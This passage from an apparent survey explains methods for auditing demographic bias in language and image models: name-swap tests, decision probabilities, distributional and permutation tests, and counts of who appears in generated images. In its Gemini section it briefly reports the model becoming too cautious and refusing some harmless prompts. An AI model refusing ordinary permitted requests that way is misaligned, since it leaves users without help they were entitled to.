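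Suppose a model recommends engineering to John 55% of the time and to Mary 45% of the time. If each pair contains one response for each name, only John gets the recommendation in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of pairs, and only Mary gets it in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. The net rate is the first percentage minus the second, or 10 percentage points, which equals the difference between 55% and 45%. This holds for any two probabilities p and q, because p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q. The plain mismatch rate, which counts differences in either direction, is 50.5%, but two responses to the same prompt would also differ 49.5% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, an auditor would easily detect the 10-point net rate but could not tell 50.5% from 49.5%.

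Over random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. That average includes many requests that leave no room for a stereotype, so the results by task are more informative. Open-ended writing produced the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, while every other model's rate was below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than those for gender except in travel, where a model might, for example, recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name.

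For GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the expected direction, so chance mismatches made up a small part of what the scorer flagged. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name was stored in Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions, so an audit that tested only one of these settings would have misjudged the other.

The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 selected tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger before that stage. This is good evidence that the method can detect bias when it exists, which makes the low rates for the finished models more believable.

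For the third measure, "axes of difference", the scorer, GPT-4o, searched for any consistent difference between the two groups' answers rather than a particular stereotype. It read batches of seven prompts with both groups' answers and listed short descriptions of the differences. It then merged duplicates and labeled every pair of answers for each remaining feature. The researchers kept the features whose imbalance was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. Across all chats with GPT-4o mini, the answers to women's names used simpler language in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, they more often used female pronouns for the main character (52.7%). Eloundou and colleagues treat these results as a proof of concept because people agreed with the scorer less here than on gender stereotypes.

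Changing "5" to "some" in the "ECE" prompt described earlier removed the difference between names, which shows why the study needed so many requests. Averaging over thousands of real requests prevents the wording of any one request from determining the result. But a replayed request still keeps the original user's writing style and choice of topic, so the method misses any bias that depends on those.

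### Yes-or-no decisions

When the output is a single word, an auditor with access to the model's token probabilities can read the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) changed only the demographic details in prompts to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They had a language model write questions about decisions, from approving a loan to granting parole, and kept 70 in which "yes" was clearly good for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts.

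A regression on the log odds of each probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), estimated the effect of each trait relative to a 60-year-old white man. An effect of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored older people. When prompts signaled race and gender through names instead of explicit labels, those advantages shrank, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

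Eloundou and colleagues put the effect for women at about 0.3 and describe it as a "roughly 34% advantage". The 34% is an increase in the odds, so an effect of 0.3 raises a 50% chance to about 57% and a 90% chance to about 92%.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) later adapted these questions into 65 stricter templates, in which only race, gender and the related grammar changed. Each template also had a neutral version that didn't mention race or gender and used the pronoun "they". Race and gender systematically affected the answers of both models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

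Christian and Mazor told the models to ignore race and gender, which partly reduced the gaps between groups but moved the answers further from those to the neutral version of the prompt. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from the neutral answer rose from 3.85 to 4.64 in log odds. It reached 9.24 when they asked the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. A comparison between groups would have missed this shift, because a model can treat all groups alike and still be strongly affected by the mention of a group. Some of the distance may come from the change to "they", though, since removing a cue also rewords the prompt.

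### A 2026 audit of pain treatment

In the United States, Black patients and patients from other racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than white patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models repeat this pattern. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations, with features such as step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a range of open-weight models, but not the leading companies' strongest models.

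Young and Matthews gave the models six cases they had prepared and, for most configurations, 50 more that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. Each prompt used either a label or a name to signal that the patient was a man or a woman and was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared the responses for each patient with those for a white man in the same case.

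Where they could, they also gave both prompts the same seed, so that the software drew the same random numbers for each. This reduced chance mismatches for most configurations without reasoning but not for those with reasoning, probably because a long chain of reasoning gives the two texts more opportunity to diverge.

The audit collected 58,080 responses and made 1,386 comparisons. None was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Six passed a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favored Black patients, who got a higher pain rating or an opioid more often.

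The evidence is strongest for pain ratings. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioids are less precise. In nine of the 238 comparisons, the audit could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid. On the six other cases, it could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in the first group of models.

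Changing the patient's demographic details altered the answer slightly more often than asking again about the same patient, by a median of half a percentage point. Even that small difference could hide a larger bias, because the mismatch rate rises with the square of the shift in probability. For a yes-or-no decision, a seven-point shift in the probability of a yes in every case would add only about half a point to the mismatch rate. The directional comparisons are therefore better evidence that the models treated the groups alike.

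In the first group of models, Google's gemma3 seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than a white man's when prompts used names to indicate demographics. The audit used two white men's names, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, a name taken from the 2004 résumé experiment. Other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used one name per group, they might have reported a bias against white men. Even with more names, it is an open question whether any name can represent a group.

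The first version of the cases, used in their pilot, included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. An audit built on those cases would have found perfect equality in those two models' ratings, because they weren't assessing the pain at all.

Differences between models were far larger than differences between patients. On the Q-Pain cases with explicit labels, the white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of gemma3's responses and 93% of those from Meta's llama3.2. A hospital can't use a counterfactual audit to learn which model is closer to good care, because the audit doesn't check responses against a right answer. A model that overprescribes to everyone equally will pass.

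## The case for testing whole distributions of text

Most of the measures described so far require the auditor to know what to look for. An auditor who counts engineering recommendations won't notice that a model gives men longer answers or warns women about debt more often. Supporters of distributional tests want to catch such differences without having to name them first. They argue that since each answer is a random draw from a distribution, the auditor should compare the two groups' whole distributions and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

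Some recent tools still compare individual answers. CAFFE, a testing framework presented in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), records a "fairness bug" whenever the responses to two counterfactual prompts differ by more than a set threshold. Like counterfactual invariance, this method is weak because it lacks a baseline for how much answers to the same prompt vary. A distributional test samples many answers to each prompt and compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

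### Bakers and accountants

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied an early version of the idea to the emotional tone of text in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening "My friend is a baker, and we" and generated 1,000 continuations, then did the same for an accountant. A scorer rated how positive each continuation was, which produced a distribution of scores for each occupation. The texts about bakers tended to be more positive. The researchers also varied countries and men's and women's names this way.

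They measured the gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance. Imagine each distribution as a heap of sand spread along a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The distance is the least work that would turn one heap into the other, where work means the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. An equivalent definition connects the distance to the selection rates of an error-rate audit:

W₁ = average over all cutoffs τ of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|,

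where S and S′ are the scores of random texts from the two prompts. If an auditor called every text above a cutoff τ "positive", the quantity between the bars would be the gap in positive rates. The Wasserstein distance averages that gap over every cutoff from 0 to 1, so nobody has to choose one.

Comparing distributions can reveal differences that averages miss. Suppose every reference letter a model writes for John scores 0.5, while half of Mary's letters score 0 and half score 1. The averages are equal, but the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores is 0.5, because the share of letters scoring above any cutoff between 0 and 1 differs by 50 percentage points.

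The distance between the score distributions for the baker and the accountant was 0.13. Huang and colleagues reported such distances without a significance test, although two finite samples from the same distribution will almost always differ a little. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two samples of 1,000 would be about 0.014 apart on average, so 0.13 is well beyond chance. Two samples of 50 would be about 0.06 apart. In a later check, people rated 50 texts about a designer and 50 about an accountant. The distance was 0.333 for the researchers' own baseline model and 0.056, about what chance alone would produce, for a version they had retrained to reduce bias.

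A small distance between two distributions of text doesn't guarantee good output. When the researchers retrained one model too strongly, it wrote almost identical text about a sheriff and a designer, and the text had little to do with either job.

### Making both texts about the same person

A scorer may react to the demographic cue itself when the model repeats it in the output. Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FairPair*, changed "white" to "black" in a sentence that insulted a white man. A standard toxicity scorer rated the new version 14% more likely to be toxic, though the insults were the same.

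They solve this by making both texts about the same person before comparing them. The model continues a prompt about John, and a second language model then changes John to Jane throughout the text. The model also continues the same prompt with Jane in place of John, and that text stays as it is. Both texts are now about Jane, so the scorer can't respond to a difference in names or pronouns.

The researchers sampled many texts for each prompt. They calculated the average difference B between the two sets, and the average differences V(John) and V(Jane) within each set. Their measure is

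F = B² / (V(John) × V(Jane)),

which is close to 1 when texts differ no more between the sets than within them. The six models they tested, all now outdated, scored between 1.00 and 1.09. Even so, t-tests found significant differences for every model except the smallest version of GPT-2. The texts that began with John more often mentioned finance, technology and ability at work, while those that began with Jane more often mentioned family, hobbies and kindness.

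The highest ratio came from the sentiment scores of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. On average, those scores differed by 0.192 between one of John's texts and one of Jane's, by 0.163 between two of John's, and by 0.208 between two of Jane's. An auditor who used only Jane's texts as the baseline would have concluded that the name made no difference.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

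Rauba and colleagues developed a more general test, which works for any change to a prompt and any model that an auditor can sample from. They call it distribution-based perturbation analysis. An auditor comparing John with Mary would follow these steps:

1. Sample k answers to John's prompt and k answers to Mary's.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
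3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.
4. Collect the similarities into two distributions. P₀ contains every pair of John's answers, k(k − 1)/2 in all. P₁ contains every pair made up of one answer to John and one to Mary, k² in all.
5. Measure how far P₀ is from P₁ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and call the result T.
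6. Shuffle the 2k answers into two new groups and repeat steps 4 and 5. After R shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that gave at least T) / (1 + R).

The last step is a permutation test. If the name has no effect, the labels "John" and "Mary" are arbitrary, so the real grouping should look like any random one. A small p-value means that few random groupings produced a divergence at least as large as the real one.

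The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P₀ + P₁)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ P₀ log₂(P₀/M) + ½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁/M),

where the sums run over the possible values. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose 80% of the similarities in P₀ are high and 20% are low, while P₁ splits 60–40. M is then 70–30, and the divergence is about 0.035.

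Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the divergence does not depend on how far apart the values are. If every similarity in P₀ were 0.50 and every one in P₁ were 0.51, the divergence would be 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.01.

If P₀ uses only answers to John, the test can miss a real difference. Suppose a model recommends engineering to John half the time and never recommends it to Mary. Two answers to John agree half the time, and an answer to John agrees with an answer to Mary half the time, so P₀ and P₁ are nearly the same. If answers to Mary are the baseline instead, the difference is obvious, because they always agree with each other. An auditor should run the test in both directions, or compare P₁ with the similarities within both groups.

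### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test is easiest to follow with one score per answer instead of a set of similarities. Suppose a scorer rates how strongly each answer encourages the user to study engineering, from 0 to 10. John's three answers score 9, 8 and 5, and Mary's score 6, 4 and 3. The averages are 7.33 and 4.33, so the gap is 3 points.

There are 20 ways to split six answers into two labeled groups of three. If the name had no effect, all 20 would be equally likely. The table shows the splits that most favor John.

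| John's group | Mary's group | Gap in averages |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6 | 5, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| 9, 8, 5 (observed) | 6, 4, 3 | 3.00 |
| 9, 8, 4 | 6, 5, 3 | 2.33 |
| The other 17 splits | | 1.67 or less |

Two of the 20 splits have a gap of at least 3 points, so the one-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. If John's answers had received the three highest scores, the p-value would have been 1/20 = 0.05, which is the lowest a one-sided test can give in an audit of this size, however biased the model is. A two-sided test, which also counts gaps in Mary's favor, can't go below 0.10.

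*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) came close to this limit when it compared four Western and four Chinese image generators by how far the faces they produced departed from a global mix of people. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value was 2/70, or about 0.029, and the next lowest was 4/70, or about 0.057. Only the most extreme split could therefore have been significant at the 5% level. The study found no significant difference for gender, race or age, and treated this as confirmation that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, but eight models are too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

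With ten answers per group, the number of splits rises to 184,756. Software usually tries a random selection of them, and 999 shuffles are enough for a p-value as low as 0.001.

### Doctors, comedians and patients' names

Rauba and colleagues designed their method to test robustness in general, and their main experiment involved roles instead of demographic groups. They asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected the answers to stay the same for four medical roles and to shift for a comedian, a child, a robot from the future and a reviewer for a machine-learning conference.

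None of the medical roles caused a significant shift in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Among the non-medical roles, the comedian and the reviewer did so in GPT-4, and all but the comedian did in GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that smaller models were less reliable. Google's Gemma-2-9B fits that conclusion, since three of the medical roles changed its answers and none of the other roles did. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B matched the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5 did, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini showed no significant shift for any role.

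The size of a divergence means little without its p-value. GPT-4's medical roles had divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them statistically significant, so values that large can easily occur by chance in this design.

The results also depended on how the researchers compared the texts. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002, but all four did with each of three other embedding models, as did the four other roles. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with energy distance also made the effects of all eight roles significant. Perhaps "Act as a doctor" does change the answers slightly and the original setup was not sensitive enough to detect it, in which case the larger models appeared stable partly because of the test.

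Longer prompts made changes harder to detect. In a separate experiment with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens. The effect of a name in a long résumé might be similarly hard to detect, although the researchers didn't test that.

In an experiment on advice about heart disease, researchers changed details about patients. Some changes, such as a different cholesterol level, should have altered the advice, while others, such as a new name, were controls that should have made no difference. The researchers measured how often their test detected each kind of change. Bias auditors could copy this design, because a test that misses a change in cholesterol is unlikely to detect a subtle effect of race. But the researchers pooled name changes with other irrelevant changes, so we can learn little from their results about the effect of names, and nothing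 about particular groups.

### Comparing answers claim by claim

An embedding summarizes a whole answer, so one important sentence can get lost. FiSCo, a method Xu, Wang and colleagues developed at Amazon (*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, 2025), breaks answers into individual claims instead.

A language model lists the claims in each of two answers. It then checks every claim in one answer against the full text of the other, in both directions. It labels a claim "entailment" if the other answer supports it, "contradiction" if the other answer conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise. The similarity of the two answers is

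S = (αC_E + βC_N + γC_C) / (C_E + C_N + C_C),

where C_E, C_N and C_C are the numbers of claims with each label, and α, β and γ are weights. The researchers start with weights of 1, 0 and 0, so S is simply the share of claims that the other answer supports. Suppose two answers make five claims each. If the second supports four of the first's claims, and the first supports three of the second's, S is 7/10.

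Their example compares two sentences about further study. In one, a software engineer plans to improve "her" skills with a master's degree in computer science. In the other, a mechanical engineer wants to improve "his" qualifications with a degree in engineering management. BERTScore, a common embedding-based measure, gives the pair a similarity of 0.95, while FiSCo gives 0.27. The researchers see a possible bias in steering women toward more technical training and men toward leadership. But the two engineers also have different specialties, so the example is better evidence that FiSCo detects differences in meaning than that a model is biased.

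People judged which of two answers was closer to a reference answer. FiSCo's similarity score matched their judgments 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the next best measure.

To compare two groups, FiSCo calculates the similarity of every pair of answers and applies Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances:

t = (S̄_between − S̄_within) / √(σ²_between/k² + σ²_within/(k(k − 1))).

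Here S̄ is an average similarity, σ² is a variance, and k is the number of answers per group. FiSCo flags a prompt when the p-value is below 0.05.

Xu and colleagues tested the whole FiSCo procedure on 82 questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten answers for the same persona and a third set for a different persona. A correct method would find no difference between the first two sets and a difference between either of them and the third. FiSCo scored 0.70 on this test, and the next best method, which counts overlapping sequences of words, scored 0.67.

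The detailed results are less encouraging. FiSCo detected only about three-quarters of the real differences, even though they could be large, as when one persona was a woman who had just left university and the other was a middle-aged man with more than ten years' experience. When both sets came from the same persona, FiSCo still reported a difference 33% to 37% of the time, whereas a test with a 5% threshold should do so about 5% of the time.

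### Twenty answers and 190 similarities

One reason to doubt FiSCo's p-values is that the t-test assumes independent observations, and FiSCo's similarity scores aren't independent. Ten answers per group yield 100 between-group and 90 within-group similarities, but all 190 come from the same 20 answers, so a single unusual answer affects 19 of them. Rauba and colleagues shuffle whole answers instead of similarity scores because of this problem, which Xu and colleagues don't address.

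The dependence doesn't obviously explain the false alarms. An unusual answer appears in a tenth of the between-group pairs and a tenth of the within-group pairs. If it is equally unlike all the others, it lowers both averages by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. It does increase the variances in the denominator, which makes the t-test less likely to find a difference. The false alarms may have another source. For instance, if GPT-4o wrote each set of ten answers together, the answers within a set would resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the persona.

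An auditor could keep FiSCo's similarity scores but replace the t-test with a permutation test on the 20 answers, which would require no further queries to the model. This would remove the doubt about dependent pairs, although the model would still have to generate each answer separately.

The 5% threshold also matters when reading FiSCo's results for real models. The table shows the share of prompts FiSCo flagged for some of the nine models it tested. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

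| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 13% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 5% | 10% |

A well-calibrated test flags about 5% of prompts even for a completely unbiased model, the same as Claude 3 Sonnet's figure for gender. The higher figures are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate for this experiment. If that rate were near the 33% to 37% from the test with personas, no figure in the table would be good evidence of bias. Comparing two sets of answers for the same group on each prompt would have provided the rate.

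Xu and colleagues also ran these models at temperature 0, so most of the variation within a group came from the different names they used. The results may not hold at ordinary temperature settings.

Tests based on average similarity can also easily miss small effects. When the output is a yes-or-no recommendation, they square the name's effect, just as a count of mismatched pairs does.

### Training a classifier to guess the group

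Some audits from 2026 avoid comparing pairs of answers. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) scores the formality of each message a model writes for men or women, then applies Welch's t-test to the scores. Each message counts only once, so the problem of dependent pairs doesn't arise, but the test can only find differences in formality.

A more open-ended method is to train a classifier to predict the group from the text. If its predictions are better than chance on texts not used in training, the two distributions must differ. An auditor can then look at which words the classifier relied on.

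Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, used this method on German résumés. They combined 30 real, anonymized job-seeker profiles with 40 German and Turkish names and had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of the open model Qwen 3 write a résumé for each combination. They then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin", a female consultant, became "Berater".

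Simple classifiers could still reliably tell the résumés written for women's names from those written for men's, relying on small differences in how often the models used formally gender-neutral words. Differences between the résumés for German and Turkish names were much weaker. The gender result is good support for distributional tests, because an auditor with a list of stereotypes would probably have missed the pattern. Screening software might also pick up the same signal from a résumé that an employer believes to be anonymous.

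Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested AI replies to library users. They wrote emails from invented users of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with questions typical of academic or public libraries. Three small open models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B, each wrote 2,500 replies for each type of library. The researchers then checked whether three kinds of classifier could predict the user's group from the 50 most common content words in the replies.

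None of the 18 tests for race was significant. For sex, only Llama-3.1's replies for academic libraries gave significant results, and the best classifier was right 55.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers traced the difference to the word "Dear", which Llama-3.1 used with the user's name to open 66.1% of its replies to women and 48.4% of its replies to men.

### What a rejection means

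When a distributional test rejects the hypothesis of no difference, the auditor learns that the cue changed the answers in a way the scorer could detect, but the change may be trivial. If a model greets users by name, the names alone can be enough to make the embeddings of its answers to John and Mary differ. Pronouns cause the same problem in stories and reference letters. A permutation test doesn't screen out these differences, because they are real and not due to chance.

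Auditors therefore have to remove such traces first. FairPair rewrites one person's texts to be about the other. Leininger and colleagues deleted names and neutralized job titles. Wang and colleagues removed titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." but left the users' names in the replies, although names are less likely to have affected their results because they limited the classifiers to 50 common words.

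Other differences are real but harmless, or even desirable. Good advice about pregnancy or prostate cancer depends on the patient's sex, and a test of whole distributions would flag the resulting differences along with harmful ones. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues make a similar point about life expectancy. Xu and colleagues describe a difference as necessary but not sufficient for bias, because judging harm depends on social context that a comparison of texts doesn't provide.

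Changing a name in the prompt usually alters a model's token probabilities at least slightly, so two output distributions are rarely exactly equal. With enough answers, a sufficiently sensitive test would reject the hypothesis of no difference for almost any model. A p-value of 0.001 could come from a serious bias measured in a small sample or a negligible one measured in a huge sample, so an auditor should also report how much the answers changed and in what respect.

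Rauba and colleagues note that failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that their similarity measure detected no shift. The distributions may still differ. The library audit compared words, so it could not have detected a model that gave some groups less accurate help in similar language.

*StereoTales* (2026) separates the search for differences from the judgment of harm. It examines stories of about 200 words that models wrote in ten languages, and looks for attributes that appear together more often than chance would explain. It uses Fisher's exact test to check significance and Cramér's V to measure the strength of each association. Human participants then judge which associations are harmful, and in a separate exercise the models judge them too.

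## The case for counting who appears in images and stories

The image prompt "a lawyer" doesn't mention any group, so an auditor has no demographic cue to swap. The auditor can't count errors either, since a white man in a suit is a good picture of a lawyer. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a third grader who asks her school's AI platform for a lawyer six times and gets a white man every time. Each picture is fine by itself, so any harm would come from her seeing six lawyers and none who looks like her.

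Supporters of composition audits conclude that auditors should count who appears across many outputs. When a prompt leaves a person's sex and race open, the generator has to fill them in. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators from Google and OpenAI, describes the result as a statement about who counts as a "default" person. The same reasoning applies to stories. It isn't odd for a language model to write one bedtime story with a boy as the hero, but a parent who reads a hundred of them might notice that there are hardly any girls.

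### Measuring the distance from a reference distribution

The auditor writes prompts that don't mention the trait of interest, samples many outputs for each prompt and labels every person shown. The auditor then compares each group's share with a reference distribution, the mix of groups that the auditor uses as a baseline.

Mucher and colleagues wrote 150 prompts asking for a person with a certain job, from a certain place or with a certain surname. A surname such as Chen is itself a demographic cue, so not all of the prompts are strictly neutral. They asked for plain portraits in the style of an ID photo, because these are easier to label, and generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the faces into white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and other, though its labels were somewhat unreliable, especially for Hispanic faces. They then compared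 each group's share of the images with US census figures for the same job, place or surname.

They measured the difference with the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P(x) is group x's share of the outputs, Q(x) is its share of the reference distribution, and the sum runs over all the groups. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that have no group in common.

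Suppose 100 images of "a manager" show 90 men and 10 women. The distance from an even split is ½(|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.40. If the real workforce is 70% male, the distance from it is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. So 40 of the men would have to be replaced with women to reach an even split, and 20 to match the workforce.

Another 100 images would give slightly different numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying share of men runs from about 83% to 94%, so the distance is between 0.33 and 0.44 from an even split and 0.13 to 0.24 from the workforce. If the auditor had generated only 20 images and 18 had shown men, the interval would run from 70% to 97%, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the model matches the workforce.

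As with the Wasserstein distance, chance alone produces a score above 0. A model that draws men and women equally often would score about 0.04 on average over 100 images. With five racial groups in roughly US proportions, a model that matched the population would score about 0.06.

The distance doesn't show which gender is overrepresented, since 90 women and 10 men are also 0.40 from an even split. Pooling prompts can hide imbalances here too. A model that draws only men as engineers and only women as nurses is 0.50 from an even split on each prompt, but 0 overall.

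### The dispute over the reference

The table compares the same 100 images of managers with four possible references. The shares are invented, but each type of reference has supporters.

| Reference | Men in the reference | Distance from 90% men |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 0.40 |
| US workforce | 70% | 0.20 |
| Workforce in the user's country | 85% | 0.05 |
| The model's training images | 90% | 0 |

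Researchers have not agreed on how often each group should appear. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that some studies aim for equal shares and others for shares that match the real world.

People who prefer an even split don't want new pictures to repeat old exclusions. Only about 5% of US lawyers are Black, as Mucher and colleagues point out, so a generator that matched the profession would draw a Black lawyer about one time in 20. An even split also requires no data about any job or country. For race, however, each group's share depends on the auditor's list of categories. With five groups, Asian people get 20% of the images, but they get 33% if the auditor divides "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian.

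The argument for using labor statistics as the standard is that a generator should at least not make the world look more unequal than it is. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, with US figures for 20 occupations. Women are 82% of social workers but only 22% of those Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew, which is too low whether the standard is the workforce or an even split. The images of nurses are harder to judge because the 65% of them in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew women is 15 points above an even split but 22 points below women's actual share of the workforce, 87%.

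Labor statistics also have to match the word in the prompt. Gupta and Brown found that "cleaner" covers two official categories, janitors (about 29% female) and maids and housekeepers (about 89% female), and they used a weighted average of 46%. Women appeared in 8% to 20% of the models' images of cleaners, which is below all three figures. A model that showed women in 50% of images would have been much harder to assess, because 50% is above the figure for janitors but below the figure for maids and housekeepers.

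US statistics are a poor reference for a user in Lagos or Seoul. OpenAI says in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it eventually wants images for unspecific prompts to suit the user's location. The choice of location can change how a whole model is judged. Of the three generators that Mucher and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the US census, partly because it drew so many Asian people, but they note that its mix was closer to the world's population. An auditor who uses the local population as the reference has to repeat the audit for each country, and members of a small minority will still rarely see themselves.

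Comparing outputs with the training data shows only how much the model has added to the imbalance it learned from. If 85% of the managers in the training images are men and 90% of those in the output are, the model has added five percentage points. Developers can use this to decide whether to fix the data or the training. The comparison is a poor standard for users, because a model that exactly copied a very skewed dataset would get a perfect score of 0.

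Outside auditors usually can't inspect the training data, but they could approximate its gender balance with a measure that *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes, the shares of male and female faces in online pictures of each job. The dataset also suggests that the image generator Midjourney exaggerates gender imbalances. Given only the names of 67 occupations, Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of them, although women are 47.1% of US workers. Eight of those 11 occupations have a published figure for women's share of the workforce, and in seven it is above that average. A model that always draws the more common sex for a job will show a workforce that is 70% male as 100% male, much as a language model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely next token, even when it is only slightly more likely.

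Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of reference to whoever uses the audit. They argue that a US public body could face constitutional problems if it required AI companies to meet racial targets, but probably not if it only measured the shares. The choice of reference matters less when an audit publishes the raw shares, because readers can check whether a different reference would change the verdict, as it does for nurses but not for social workers.

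### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google had to withdraw an attempt to correct the demographic shares in generated images. It had added image generation to its Gemini app three weeks earlier, and users found that the app drew racially diverse people when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and included non-white people among the US Founding Fathers (MobileSyrup, 2024). Critics complained that it downplayed or ignored white people. Google suspended the generation of images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

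Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company has users all over the world, so it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

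An audit that used only neutral prompts and compared the results with an even split might well have given this version of Gemini an excellent score. The fault was applying the same reference to every request, when the right one for Nazi-era soldiers is close to 100% white. An audit therefore also needs prompts for which variety would be a mistake. OpenAI now runs such a test, using prompts such as "The founding fathers" and counting how often the people in the images have the expected traits. The rate was 92% for DALL·E 3, its earlier generator, and 97% for the one built into GPT-4o.

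Corrections can also overshoot on ordinary prompts. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, tested instructions meant to change the mix of people shown. The instructions had little effect on DALL·E 3, but they often made xAI's Grok-2 Image produce outputs that were all alike. The total variation distance would detect this, because 100 images of women are as far from an even split as 100 images of men.

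### Image generators from 2023 to 2026

Two studies from 2023 established composition audits for images. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten prompts. Gupta and Brown summarize its finding on occupations as showing that the people DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew matched historical stereotypes more closely than they matched the current workforce. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues, covered about 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the images. Another 2023 study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, reported that the share of women in DALL·E 2's images was within five percentage points of US labor statistics for only eight of 43 occupations.

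Newer models have not improved steadily. Gupta and Brown found that men appeared in 77% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81% from its successor SDXL and 70% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, though all three models are now old.

Developers have published some counts. OpenAI generated 20 images for each of a set of prompts such as "a doctor". The share of men fell from 86% with DALL·E 3 to 79% with GPT-4o's generator, and the share of white people fell from 90% to 67%.

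OpenAI also said that no single balance is correct, and it preferred two measures of variety that don't explicitly use a reference. One is the share of prompts for which the 20 images show more than one gender, which rose from 35% to 46%. This measure is very lenient, since one woman among 20 doctors is enough to count as variety. The other is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p for two groups with shares p, which is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 for an even split. Entropy still has the even split built in as a reference, and a score of 1 means the same as a total variation distance of 0 from that split.

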